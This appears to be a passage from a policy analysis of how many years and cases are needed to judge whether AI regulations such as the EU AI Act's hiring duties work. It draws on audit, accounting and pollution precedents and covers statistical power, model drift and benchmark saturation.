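New York's employers choose and pay the auditors of their hiring software. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement for their yearly pollution audits, which began in 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years, with four changes:

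- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who was assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. Emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, which is modest compared with the normal variation between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters.

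Both effects were visible within about two years. The old system had already run for more than a decade, and most factories over the limit were still getting clean reports. If an evaluator had found weak results after three years of the old audits, waiting until year ten would not have helped, because the auditors' incentives stayed the same. The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also cannot show whether auditors and factories would have found ways around the new system after five or ten years.

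Parts of this design would be easier to use for AI than for factories. A technician checking a pollution reading has to visit the chimney, and emissions may have changed since the audit. A second auditor could check an audit of hiring software by running the same version of the tool on the same applications, if the vendor had kept both.

If New York assigned auditors at random, it could expect more accurate audits within a year or two, but it would have less reason than Gujarat had to expect a change in behavior, in this case employers changing their tools. Gujarat could punish factories that exceeded a legal limit on emissions, so an honest audit put a factory at risk of a penalty, whereas Local Law 144 sets no comparable limit.

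### The Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Companies still pay their own auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts they check, must hire them. A new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the audit firms. Section 404 also requires companies to assess their internal controls, the procedures for preventing errors and fraud in their accounts, and requires larger companies to have an auditor check those controls.

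The timetable slipped, as it has for the EU AI Act. Larger companies had to get their controls audited starting in late 2004, but regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for small companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

The number of companies that had to correct published accounts, an obvious measure of the act's success, rose until 2006, four years after the act, and then fell sharply. As with the reporting effect, the early rise probably came from stricter checks rather than worse accounts.

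Even the later fall does not prove that the law worked. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared to have improved and that compliance costs had fallen over time. But it found only weak evidence that the act had caused the improvement, and it could not determine whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs. Researchers had no good comparison group because the main parts of the act had applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, while stock exchanges, investors and auditors were also reacting to the scandals.

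The delay for small companies created a comparison group. Only companies with more than $75 million of publicly traded shares had to comply in 2004, and Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, compared those just above the line with those just below it. Section 404 made companies report their earnings more cautiously, but it also raised their audit costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small companies. This result is much clearer than those of most studies of the act, but it applies only to companies near the threshold and to the expensive first years.

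The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful precedent for the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which will also apply to a whole industry at once and so leave no comparison group. Ten years of data did not make up for that gap with Sarbanes-Oxley, and a few more years are unlikely to do so for the AI Act. AI auditing also lacks the long-established profession and detailed standards that accounting had before 2002, so its early audits will probably vary more in quality, and improvements may take longer to show.

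### Pollution-prevention plans

The best evidence on risk-management rules comes from US state laws that made factories plan how to use or release fewer toxic chemicals. Each factory had to study its production process, set goals and write a plan, but in most cases it did not have to carry the plan out.

In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to reduce their toxic releases. *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared factories in those states with factories elsewhere, using data on about 31,000 plants. Factories that had to plan cut their releases by about 30% more than the others. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law, and Bennear could not detect it after that.

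The effect may have faded because factories made the cheap improvements first and then ran out of them, or because planning turned into paperwork. Factories in other states may also have caught up, in which case the law made the improvement happen sooner. That would still have been useful, because it kept some toxic chemicals out of the air and water in the meantime. Anyone who evaluated the law only in year three would have concluded that it worked, but by year eight they might have found no effect.

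Part of the apparent effect may also come from the reporting rules. Factories report their releases to a national register, but only for chemicals they use above a certain quantity. A factory whose use drops just below that quantity stops reporting, so its recorded releases fall to zero even though its real ones have barely changed. In a later paper, *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the recorded fall in Massachusetts. SB 53's computing threshold could distort incident counts in the same way.

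Researchers rarely have even this much to work with. According to Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), it makes sense for a government to regulate planning when companies differ widely and the harm they cause is hard to measure. If companies are alike, the government can require a particular technology instead, and if it can measure the harm each company causes, it can set a limit. These same conditions make planning rules hard to evaluate. Inspectors can check that a plan exists, but they need to know a company well to tell a serious plan from one written to satisfy them.

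Bennear could measure an outcome only because the national register covered factories in every state, whether or not the state had a planning law. SB 53 requires developers to write safety frameworks and follow them, which is stricter than most of the state planning laws, but nobody keeps a public yearly record of dangerous behaviour by all AI models. Without one, an evaluator who read every framework still couldn't tell whether risk had fallen by 30% or not at all.

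### What makes the delay longer or shorter

The frequency of the harm matters a great deal, but a raw count of cases can mislead because many cases can share one cause. California recorded roughly 1,000 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year in the late 1990s. A single outbreak in 2014 made 490 Californians ill and put about 186 of them (38%) in hospital, nearly a fifth of a typical year's total. In King County, outbreaks helped push the hospitalisation rate up by 60% between 2013 and 2015, so researchers turned to illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report, which were about 8.5 times as common. According to Ho and colleagues, short periods of hospital data often produce false positives, and better methods lack the power to detect even substantial effects.

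AI harms are likely to cluster in the same way. A vendor's update that makes its hiring tool reject more women could affect thousands of applicants at hundreds of employers in the same week. An evaluator who treated them as independent cases would be far too confident. The number of separate tools or vendors is a better guide to how much evidence there is.

A disclosure rule also works faster if people see the information when they are choosing and have an alternative. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that showing hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received the warning were less likely to get another. People who received a breach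 letter had to do more to act on it and had less to gain. When the data broker ChoicePoint lost the records of 163,000 people, fewer than 10% accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

Someone choosing a chatbot, much like a diner choosing a restaurant, can switch in minutes, but few job applicants can turn down an employer over its hiring software. A disclosure rule for consumer AI products could therefore change behaviour within months, while one for hiring tools may have to work through regulators, journalists or lawsuits, which takes years.

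How long an audit rule takes to show results depends heavily on who chooses, pays and checks the auditor. The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence for this, because only these arrangements changed while the law and the factories stayed the same. If auditors depend on the companies they examine, more time may produce more reports without making them more accurate.

A rule that mainly affects new products can't have its full effect until the old ones are replaced. If factories replace a type of machine every 20 years, at an even rate, a rule on new machines will cover only 10% of them after two years. A rule on new AI models will cover nearly all of those in use within about a year if developers replace their models every year. The delay should therefore be shorter for AI rules, at least for chatbots and other products that run on the developer's own servers. The difference is smaller for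 software inside medical devices or machinery, and for models that anyone can download, because old copies remain in use.

### Delays by type of rule

The periods in the table run from the date each rule began to apply or, for Gujarat, from the start of the trial.

| Type | Rule | Time until practice changed | Time until harm changed | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Los Angeles restaurant grades | Under 6 months for inspection scores | No reliable effect on illness | Scores stayed up to the end of 1998, when the data stop |
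| Disclosure | King County restaurant ratings | No clear change in food handling | No appreciable effect | Not applicable |
| Disclosure | State data breach laws | Unclear; studies disagree | About 1 year for a small fall in identity theft | Unclear |
| Audit | Gujarat pollution audits, old system | Most violations still unreported after more than 10 years | Not measured | Not applicable |
| Audit | Gujarat pollution audits, new system | Within 2 years for honest reporting | About 2 years for emissions | Not measured after the trial |
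| Audit | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | More corrected accounts for 4 years, then fewer | Reporting seemed better after 10 years, but the cause was unproven | Unclear |
| Risk management | State pollution-prevention planning laws | Within the first 6 years | Within the first 6 years for toxic releases | No detectable difference after about 6 years |

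## Calculating how many cases and years are needed

Some older rules changed behaviour within months and others had shown nothing after ten years, so an evaluator has to estimate the wait for each new rule separately. The time from the application date to a sound judgment is the sum of four periods:

1. the start-up delay, until enough organisations or products fall under the duties
2. the delay until those organisations change their practice
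3. the time it takes for enough cases to accumulate after the change
4. the time researchers need to collect and analyse the data

Evaluators can only estimate the length of the first two periods, usually from similar rules. They can calculate the third once they decide the smallest effect they want to detect. Cases from the first two periods are best left out of the comparison, because the rule applied then but had not yet changed much.

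### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. "Detects" normally means that the result is statistically significant at the 5% level, which would happen by chance only 5% of the time if the rule had no effect. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power. *Replication of null results* points out that a study with 80% power will still miss a real effect of the assumed size 20% of the time.

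Early studies of rare harms have much less power than that. If a rule cuts serious incidents from an average of 20 a year to 14, the power of a simple before-and-after comparison depends on how many years of data it has:

| Years of data on each side of the change | Power to detect a fall from 20 to 14 a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 5 | 64% |
| 7.3 | 80% |

With one year of data from before the rule and one year from after, the study would miss a 30% fall in serious incidents more than four times out of five. A newspaper could then truthfully report that the study found no significant effect, and most readers would conclude that the rule had failed.

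"No effect found" is therefore different from "no effect", and the confidence interval helps to tell them apart. Neither of these two invented studies finds a significant change:

| | Incidents before | Incidents after | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small study | 20 | 17 | −15% | −55% to +62% |
| Large study | 2,000 | 1,980 | −1% | −7% to +5% |

The small study's results are consistent with the rule having more than halved incidents or having made them much more common, so they provide almost no evidence either way. The large study is good evidence that the rule did little. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests for showing that an effect is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides in advance what size of change would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a change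 that large. If legislators had said they cared about changes of 10% or more, the large study would pass this test and the small one would not.

### How many years a rare harm takes

For rare events, a formula gives the number of years of data needed on each side of the change. If *a* is the average yearly count before the change, *b* is the average yearly count after it, and *T* is the number of years on each side, the expected totals are *aT* and *bT*.

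If the events are independent, their total varies by chance according to a Poisson distribution. Unless the total is very small, its square root has a standard deviation of about 1/2, however large the total is. The difference between two such square roots therefore has a standard deviation of √(1/4 + 1/4), or about 0.707.

A result is significant at the 5% level if the difference is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. To land beyond that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations further out, which makes 2.80 in total. So

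√(*aT*) − √(*bT*) = 2.80 × 0.707 = 1.98.

Squaring both sides and solving for *T* gives

*T* = 3.92 / (√*a* − √*b*)².

| Incidents a year before | After | Fall | Years needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 30% | 0.73 (about 9 months) |
| 20 | 10 | 50% | 2.3 |
| 20 | 14 | 30% | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 30% | 73 |

The wait is ten times as long if the harm is ten times as rare, and it grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* sets out a standard formula for comparing counts. For the fall from 20 to 14, that formula gives 7.4 years, so the square-root method is accurate enough for planning.

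These figures underestimate the wait if incidents come in batches. If every fault in a piece of software causes three recorded incidents, the 20 incidents come from only six or seven separate faults, and the wait triples from 7.3 years to 22.

The formula also assumes as many years of data from before the change as after it. Few evaluators of AI rules will have that. For a fall from 20 to 14 incidents a year, the length of the baseline changes the wait as follows:

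| Years of baseline data | Years needed after the change |
|---|---|
| 3 | No number is enough |
| 5 | 13.8 |
| 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 5.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.7 |

Three years of baseline data are too few to estimate the rate before the rule precisely. It could have been 17 or 23 a year, and more years of data under the rule won't improve that estimate.

Adding older records can therefore help more than waiting longer. In 1996 the Canadian province of Ontario let bars close at 2 a.m. instead of 1 a.m., and researchers wanted to know whether more people died in late-night car crashes as a result. Because the data were expensive, McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, first calculated how much statistical power they would provide. Starting the monthly series in 1992 instead of 1994 raised the power to detect a change of one standard deviation from 76% to 87%,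 which persuaded the researchers and their funder that the two extra years were worth buying.

### How many applicants a hiring study needs

Hiring produces far more cases than accidents do. Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a rise in the share of women a tool selects, from 40% to 45%. The number of women needed in each period is

*n* = 7.85 × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55] / (0.45 − 0.40)² ≈ 1,530,

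where 7.85 is the square of the same 2.80 standard deviations, before rounding. A large employer might receive that many applications in a few weeks.

The calculation treats each applicant as independent evidence, which is wrong if applicants to the same employer tend to get similar results. One employer may select most people who apply and another almost nobody. The correction is to multiply the sample size by the design effect, 1 + ρ(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of applicants per employer and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their results, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20.

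With 100 applicants per employer and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95. The study then needs 1,530 × 5.95 ≈ 9,100 women in each period, from 91 employers.

| Women per employer | Correlation | Women needed in each period | Employers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 2,980 | 149 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3,040 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 9,100 | 91 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 31,800 | 318 |
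| 1,000 | 0.05 | 78,000 | 78 |

Collecting ten times as many applications from each employer reduces the number of employers needed only from 91 to 78. With a correlation of 0.05, no amount of data per employer would bring it below 77. For the same reason, the planners of a national health survey in Germany concluded that sampling more places is more efficient than sampling more people in each place (*German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)*). The 44 audit reports that researchers found in New York would be too few for this study even if their data were perfect. If all 91 employers rented their software from the same five vendors, they could provide little more evidence than five employers would.

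Measuring a change in the gap between two groups takes even more data. If the tool selects 50% of men in both periods and the share of women it selects rises from 40% to 45%, the impact ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The evaluator needs about 3,100 women and 3,100 men in each period to show that the gap has narrowed, before allowing for any clustering.

The same calculation applies to tests with fictitious applications, which usually measure smaller effects. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* used more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Detecting a *change* in such a gap is much harder. Suppose Colorado's law narrows the gap between men and women by 1 percentage point and employers reply to about 25% of applications. Detecting that change by comparing Denver with Salt Lake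 City would require roughly 940,000 applications. Sending matched pairs to the same job removes some of the noise, but even if it cut the number by four-fifths, the test would be more than twice as large as the 83,000-application study. A test of a practical size in Colorado could detect only a much larger effect.

### A full example: the AI Act's hiring duties

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. The table below adds up the wait for a study that tries to detect the rise from 40% to 45% at employers whose tools the duties cover. All the durations are assumptions.

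| Period | What has to happen | Central assumption | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | At least 91 employers in the study use a new or redesigned tool, since the Act exempts most older ones | 12 months | 6 | 24 |
| Change in practice | Vendors find and fix faults, and employers install the fixed version | 12 months | 6 | 24 |
| Accumulating cases | Each employer receives 100 applications from women | 12 months | 3 | 24 |
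| Collection and analysis | Researchers obtain, clean and analyse the records | 9 months | 6 | 18 |
| **Total** | | **45 months** | **21** | **90** |
| **Date of judgment** | | **September 2031** | **September 2029** | **June 2035** |

The central estimate is close to official practice. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), its internal guidance on making and reviewing laws, suggests that an evaluation needs at least three to four years of data on how a law has applied, plus time to collect the data and write the report. This rule of thumb covers EU laws in general, so it does not account for how common the harm is.

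The first two periods are the least certain. They could overlap, because a vendor that prepares early may launch a tool whose faults it has already fixed. If all the change in practice happened during the start-up period, the central estimate would fall by a year, to September 2030. But vendors could keep selling exempt tools for years, in which case even the 24 months in the "long" column might be too short.

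The last period depends partly on what vendors record. The Commission's template for monitoring systems after sale will not be binding, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. If each vendor keeps different records, researchers will need longer to make them comparable.

The assumed size of the effect matters at least as much as any of the delays. If the duties raised the selection rate only from 40% to 42.5%, the study would need four times as many women in each period, about 36,200 from 362 employers. Waiting for more applications at the original 91 employers would not be enough.

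The example is also only a before-and-after comparison. Adding an equally large comparison group doubles the number needed in each group and period, to about 18,200 women from 182 employers. This may take no longer if the employers are easy to recruit, but it costs much more.

Judging the effect on serious incidents would take much longer. If the duties reduced them from 20 a year to 14, the third period would last 88 months instead of 12. The total would be 121 months, which would delay the judgment until January 2038. That date also assumes 7.3 years of consistent records from before the change, which would have had to begin around 2020. If counting started in December 2026, the baseline would cover only one year before the duties apply. An evaluator could then not reliably detect a fall smaller than one from 20 to about nine a year, however long the rule had been in force.

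### What shortens the wait

Pooling jurisdictions helps most with rare harms. If ten countries each had 20 incidents a year and the same rule cut them to 14 in each, the combined figures would be 200 and 140. Nine months of data before the rule and nine months after would then be enough to detect the drop, whereas one country alone would need more than seven years of each. The countries have to define an incident in the same way, and they should count a single failure only once, even if it occurs in a product they all use.

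When an evaluator compares places that have a rule with places that do not, the number of places matters more than the number of cases, which limits how much pooling can help. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) calculates that with only 50 US states, even in the best case, where 25 are assigned to a policy at random and 25 go without it, a study could detect only effects larger than 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large effect. Testing whether the policy works better in some kinds of state than in others raises the threshold to about 1.2. Merging different laws into one category makes the groups more even but makes it less clear which law the result describes. The AI Act starts on the same date in all 27 EU member states, so pooling them adds cases but no comparison group.

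Evaluators can answer a narrower question sooner by using intermediate measures, such as how quickly vendors fix reported faults. Suppose the share of faults fixed within a month rises from 30% before the rule to 50% after it. An evaluator needs only about 90 faults from each period to detect that change, provided the faults are reasonably independent. *Implementation of a children’s hospital-wide central venous catheter insertion and maintenance bundle* (Helder, Kornelisse and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan to track bloodstream infections over 48 months and check every quarter whether staff were following the new hygiene procedures. If staff were ignoring the procedures, the hospital could find out within months, without waiting for the infection figures, although good adherence would not prove that infections had fallen.

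Following the same employers over time also greatly reduces the amount of data needed. The figure of 91 employers assumes a fresh sample in each period. If the evaluator returns to the same employers, lasting differences between them cancel out. If 80% of the variation between employers is lasting, 30 employers with 100 women each would be enough.

Studying only the people or organisations that the rule could affect also reduces the number of cases needed. NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) used records on 37.5 million people to study what happened when US states extended Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, to more adults on low incomes. Enrolment among those adults rose by 12 percentage points more than in other states, and their death rate fell by 2.5% relative to those states. If the whole benefit went to the people who enrolled because of the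 change, their own risk of death fell by about 21%, but they were only one in eight of the people studied, and the rest diluted the result. The sample has to grow with the square of the dilution, so finding the 2.5% effect takes roughly 1 / 0.12² ≈ 69 times as many people as finding the 21% effect would.

By the same arithmetic, if only a quarter of covered employers comply with an AI rule, the evaluator needs 16 times as many cases as it would with full compliance. Dropping the employers that ignored the rule is a bad fix, because those that complied were probably more careful to begin with. It is safer to drop only employers that the rule could not have affected, such as those whose tools are exempt.

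Reporting the same data over shorter periods does not increase statistical power. Twenty incidents a year are still 20 incidents when an agency reports them monthly, although monthly figures make it easier to see when a change began.

### Looking at the data too often

Politicians and journalists will not wait until 2031 to ask whether the AI Act is working, and evaluators will want to look at the data as they come in. Each look gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. For a measure that a rule has not changed at all, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false alarm if researchers test the growing data at regular intervals, each time at the 5% level:

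| Number of looks | Probability of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

An agency that tested its figures every quarter for five years would have a one in four chance of announcing an effect that did not exist. Half of these false alarms would suggest that the rule had made things worse. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that a false alarm becomes certain with enough tests. The same problem arises when several research teams each test the data once, at different times, and only the team with a significant result gets attention.

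Even when the effect is real, an early significant result tends to exaggerate it. With 20 incidents in the year before a rule, the count for the following year would have to drop to nine or fewer to be significant. If the true average is now 14, a significant result after one year will show a fall of at least 11, when the real fall is six.

Medical researchers who check results during a study fix the number of looks in advance and demand stronger evidence at each one. For five equally spaced looks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. The study then needs somewhat more cases in total to keep the same power. A more flexible method, called alpha spending, sets in advance how much of the 5% each look may use, so that most of it can be kept for the end.

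These methods usually assume that the data from earlier looks stay the same, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". AI incident reports could easily violate this assumption, because companies may file late, correct earlier reports or reclassify incidents after an investigation. The count for the first quarter may be quite different a year later. An evaluator should at least save a copy of the data at each look and leave out the most recent months, for which many reports are still missing.

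Vaccine safety monitoring is a good model for an agency that must monitor a rule continuously. Health authorities cannot wait years to learn that a vaccine is dangerous, so they test the data as they come in. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that with one common method, MaxSPRT, they set the threshold for an alarm before monitoring begins, based on how many times they plan to test and how much data they expect each time. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 18 such studies, found that 56% tested the data weekly and 28% monthly. Two-thirds of the studies only looked for warning signs, and the rest followed up with a more rigorous analysis of any they found. An agency could likewise check each month for a sharp rise in harm after an AI rule begins, and investigate any alarm before judging the rule.

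## Separating the rule's effect from changes in the technology

The central estimate of the time needed to judge the AI Act's hiring duties was 45 months, and few AI products stay the same for that long. By the end of such a study, vendors may have replaced the original systems, people may be using the new ones for other purposes, the law's definitions may no longer fit, and the chosen measure may no longer distinguish good systems from bad ones. Any of these changes can raise or lower the results even if the rule has no effect.

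### Systems that disappear during the study

Many companies build their software on a language model rented from a developer, who decides when to change or withdraw it. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined how this affects a fairness audit. In September 2025, Facchini had four models act as a venture investor and decide how much to invest in a start-up. The pitches were identical except for the founder's name and university. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and the platform hosting DeepSeek's model had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used.

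OpenAI still offered GPT-4.1 under the same name, but the model's behaviour had changed. In 2025 it gave more money to founders with French names than to those with white American names, and a year later that gap was gone. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The nine effects Facchini tracked differed significantly between the two years when tested together, though no single one passed the strictest test. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model itself or only how it ran the model.

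Like the older models, the newer ones favored elite graduates. This preference appeared in all 16 test runs across five developers, but it could take a different form in the newer models. DeepSeek's old model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor did so 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. Auditors who checked only the amounts would have recorded a large improvement.

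New York lets an employer rely on a bias audit for a year, but the developers and the hosting platform in Facchini's study promised at most six months' notice before retiring a model, and some promised none. In both cases that Facchini could check, the developer gave less notice than its own policy stated. Some results also changed within five weeks, but Facchini repeated each run only once, so it is unclear how much of the change was ordinary variation. An evaluator should repeat the baseline test several times to measure that variation.

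### Uses that change

A system can also cause more harm because people give it more to do. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, according to Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

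An evaluator who counted accidents caused by AI agents doing freelance work in late 2025 would probably have found very few, because agents could do so little of that work. If companies hand over more projects as agents improve, accidents are likely to rise under almost any rule, and comparing later counts with the 2025 count would make even a good rule look like a failure.

### Fairness drift in Cook County

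The world around a system can change while the system stays the same. When such changes open or close gaps between groups after the system goes into use, researchers call this "fairness drift." Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measured it in property taxes in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago.

The county taxes each home in proportion to its assessed value. For years the county assessor had valued cheap homes too highly relative to their sale prices, so their owners paid a higher effective tax rate. The county then replaced its simpler statistical models and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model, in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Each area's values normally stay fixed for three years after a reassessment.

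Liu measured fairness as the slope of the ratio of assessed value to sale price as the price rises, with both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of zero means the assessor treats cheap and expensive homes alike, and a negative slope means cheap homes are over-assessed relative to expensive ones. Liu used difference-in-differences, with the county's other areas as the comparison. The main analysis of Chicago covered 176,567 sales.

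| Area and year of the new model | Slope beforehand | Effect of the new model | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22, about half the distortion | The old values were inaccurate |
| Northern suburbs, 2022 | About −0.22 | None detectable | The old values were already fairly accurate |
| Southern suburbs, 2023 | −0.46 in 2017, −0.39 by 2023 | None detectable | House prices had already corrected part of the distortion, then stalled |

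In Chicago, the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% relative to that of a $543,000 home, which would save the cheaper home's owner roughly $660 a year. The evidence is weaker than the number of sales suggests because there are only three areas to compare. The p-value for the average effect was 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether Liu also allowed for the racial make-up of neighbourhoods.

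In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while prices in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. Assessed values were frozen, so the over-assessment of cheap homes shrank without any reassessment, and the slope moved nearly a fifth closer to zero, from −0.46 to −0.38. When the new model arrived in 2023, prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest. The model was trained on data from the boom and set values in those neighbourhoods too high.

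The model would have looked like a success if evaluated only in Chicago and useless if evaluated only in the southern suburbs. Annual audits can mislead in the same way. In the southern suburbs, they would probably have shown valuations getting fairer from 2017 to 2020, and a reader could have credited the assessor, who had changed nothing. In a faster market, a gap could also open soon after one audit and go unnoticed until the next. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit model that passes its audit at launch. Six months later, its overall accuracy is the same, but the gap between groups has passed the limit, and nobody is measuring it.

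Liu suggests auditing when the market changes instead of on a fixed schedule. The county could calculate the ratio of assessed value to price from sales records at any time, and order a full audit when the ratios for cheap and expensive homes diverge. Liu has not shown that this works better than a fixed schedule. For hiring software, an employer could check every month, at little cost, for a shift in who applies.

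### A definition that fits and duties that do not

On 25 November 2022, China finalised its rules on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to generate or alter text, images, audio and video. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later, and the rules took effect on 10 January 2023. Neuillé (2025) argues in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that the spread of generative AI quickly made the rules inadequate and even their terminology obsolete.

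The legal definition of "deep synthesis" still fitted chatbots, though the term may have gone out of fashion. In AGORA's translation, the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) include technology for "question-and-answer dialogues" in that definition. They also require a label on "smart dialogue" services that might mislead the public.

The duties were a worse fit than the definition. Officials had written them mainly with deepfakes in mind, according to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). A label can warn people about a fake video but does much less about a chatbot's false answers. The rules also left out services that work offline. Regulators published a draft of new measures on generative AI in April 2023, adopted the final version on 10 July and applied it from 15 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's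 *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

An evaluator of the deep-synthesis rules had only about seven months before other rules covered nearly the same systems. Generative AI was also becoming popular during those months, so the amount of AI-generated text would have grown whether or not the labels worked. Comparing the amount before and after the rules took effect would have been a poor test of the labels.

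Technical definitions can also become outdated if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Some of those models would fall below the computing threshold in California's SB 53, and reported incidents could then decline because the law covers a smaller share of the dangerous models.

### A test that every system passes

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, and the problems were too hard to separate most models. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the tier as saturated, meaning it has become too easy to separate the best models.

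In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the top models' scores were statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level that seems achievable. Older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the questions secret made little difference, but benchmarks compiled by experts lasted longer.

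Akhtar and colleagues also give a formula that an evaluator could use to decide when a test needs replacing:

saturation index = exp(−*R*²),

where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is exp(−4) = 0.02, so the test still separates the top models. If the gap is only 0.3 times its standard error, the index is exp(−0.09) = 0.91, and the differences between them are probably noise.

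A saturated test can make a good rule look harmful. Suppose a rule requires developers to reduce dangerous answers, and the evaluator measures how often models refuse dangerous requests. Over two years, the regulated developers' models improve from 80% to 99%, and the unregulated developers' models improve from 60% to 98%. Difference-in-differences gives 19 − 38 = −19 percentage points, as if the rule had made models much less safe. But the regulated models started at 80%, so they could not have gained more than 20 points on this test, however safe they became.

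Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, solved six of the original 48 problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, so counting every problem solved at least once raises the score to 17%. The testing software can change scores far more. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and nearly 100% with a custom version (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). An evaluator who switched from the standard software to the custom version midway through a study could record a gain of about 37 points without any change in the model.

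### Splitting a change in the error rate

When vendors replace their systems during a study, an evaluator can divide the change in the average error rate into two parts. One comes from improvements to systems that stay in use, and the other from replacing old systems with new ones.

Suppose, with invented figures, that hiring tools wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants in the year before a rule. Two years later, the old tools still handle 40% of applications, and their error rate has fallen to 8%. New tools handle the other 60%, with an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is now 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.2%, a fall of 3.8 percentage points.

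Improvements to the old tools account for 0.4 × (8 − 10) = −0.8 points of this, and replacement for 0.6 × (5 − 10) = −3.0 points. This split does not isolate the rule's effect, because vendors might have fixed some faults in the old tools anyway, and the rule might have made the new tools better than they would otherwise have been. To estimate that effect, the evaluator needs the same figures from a place without the rule. Suppose the error rate of the old tools there fell only to 9.5%, the new tools had an error rate of 5.5%, and replacement was equally fast.

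| Change in the average error rate (percentage points) | With the rule | Without the rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the same systems | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| From replacing systems | −3.0 | −2.7 | −0.3 |
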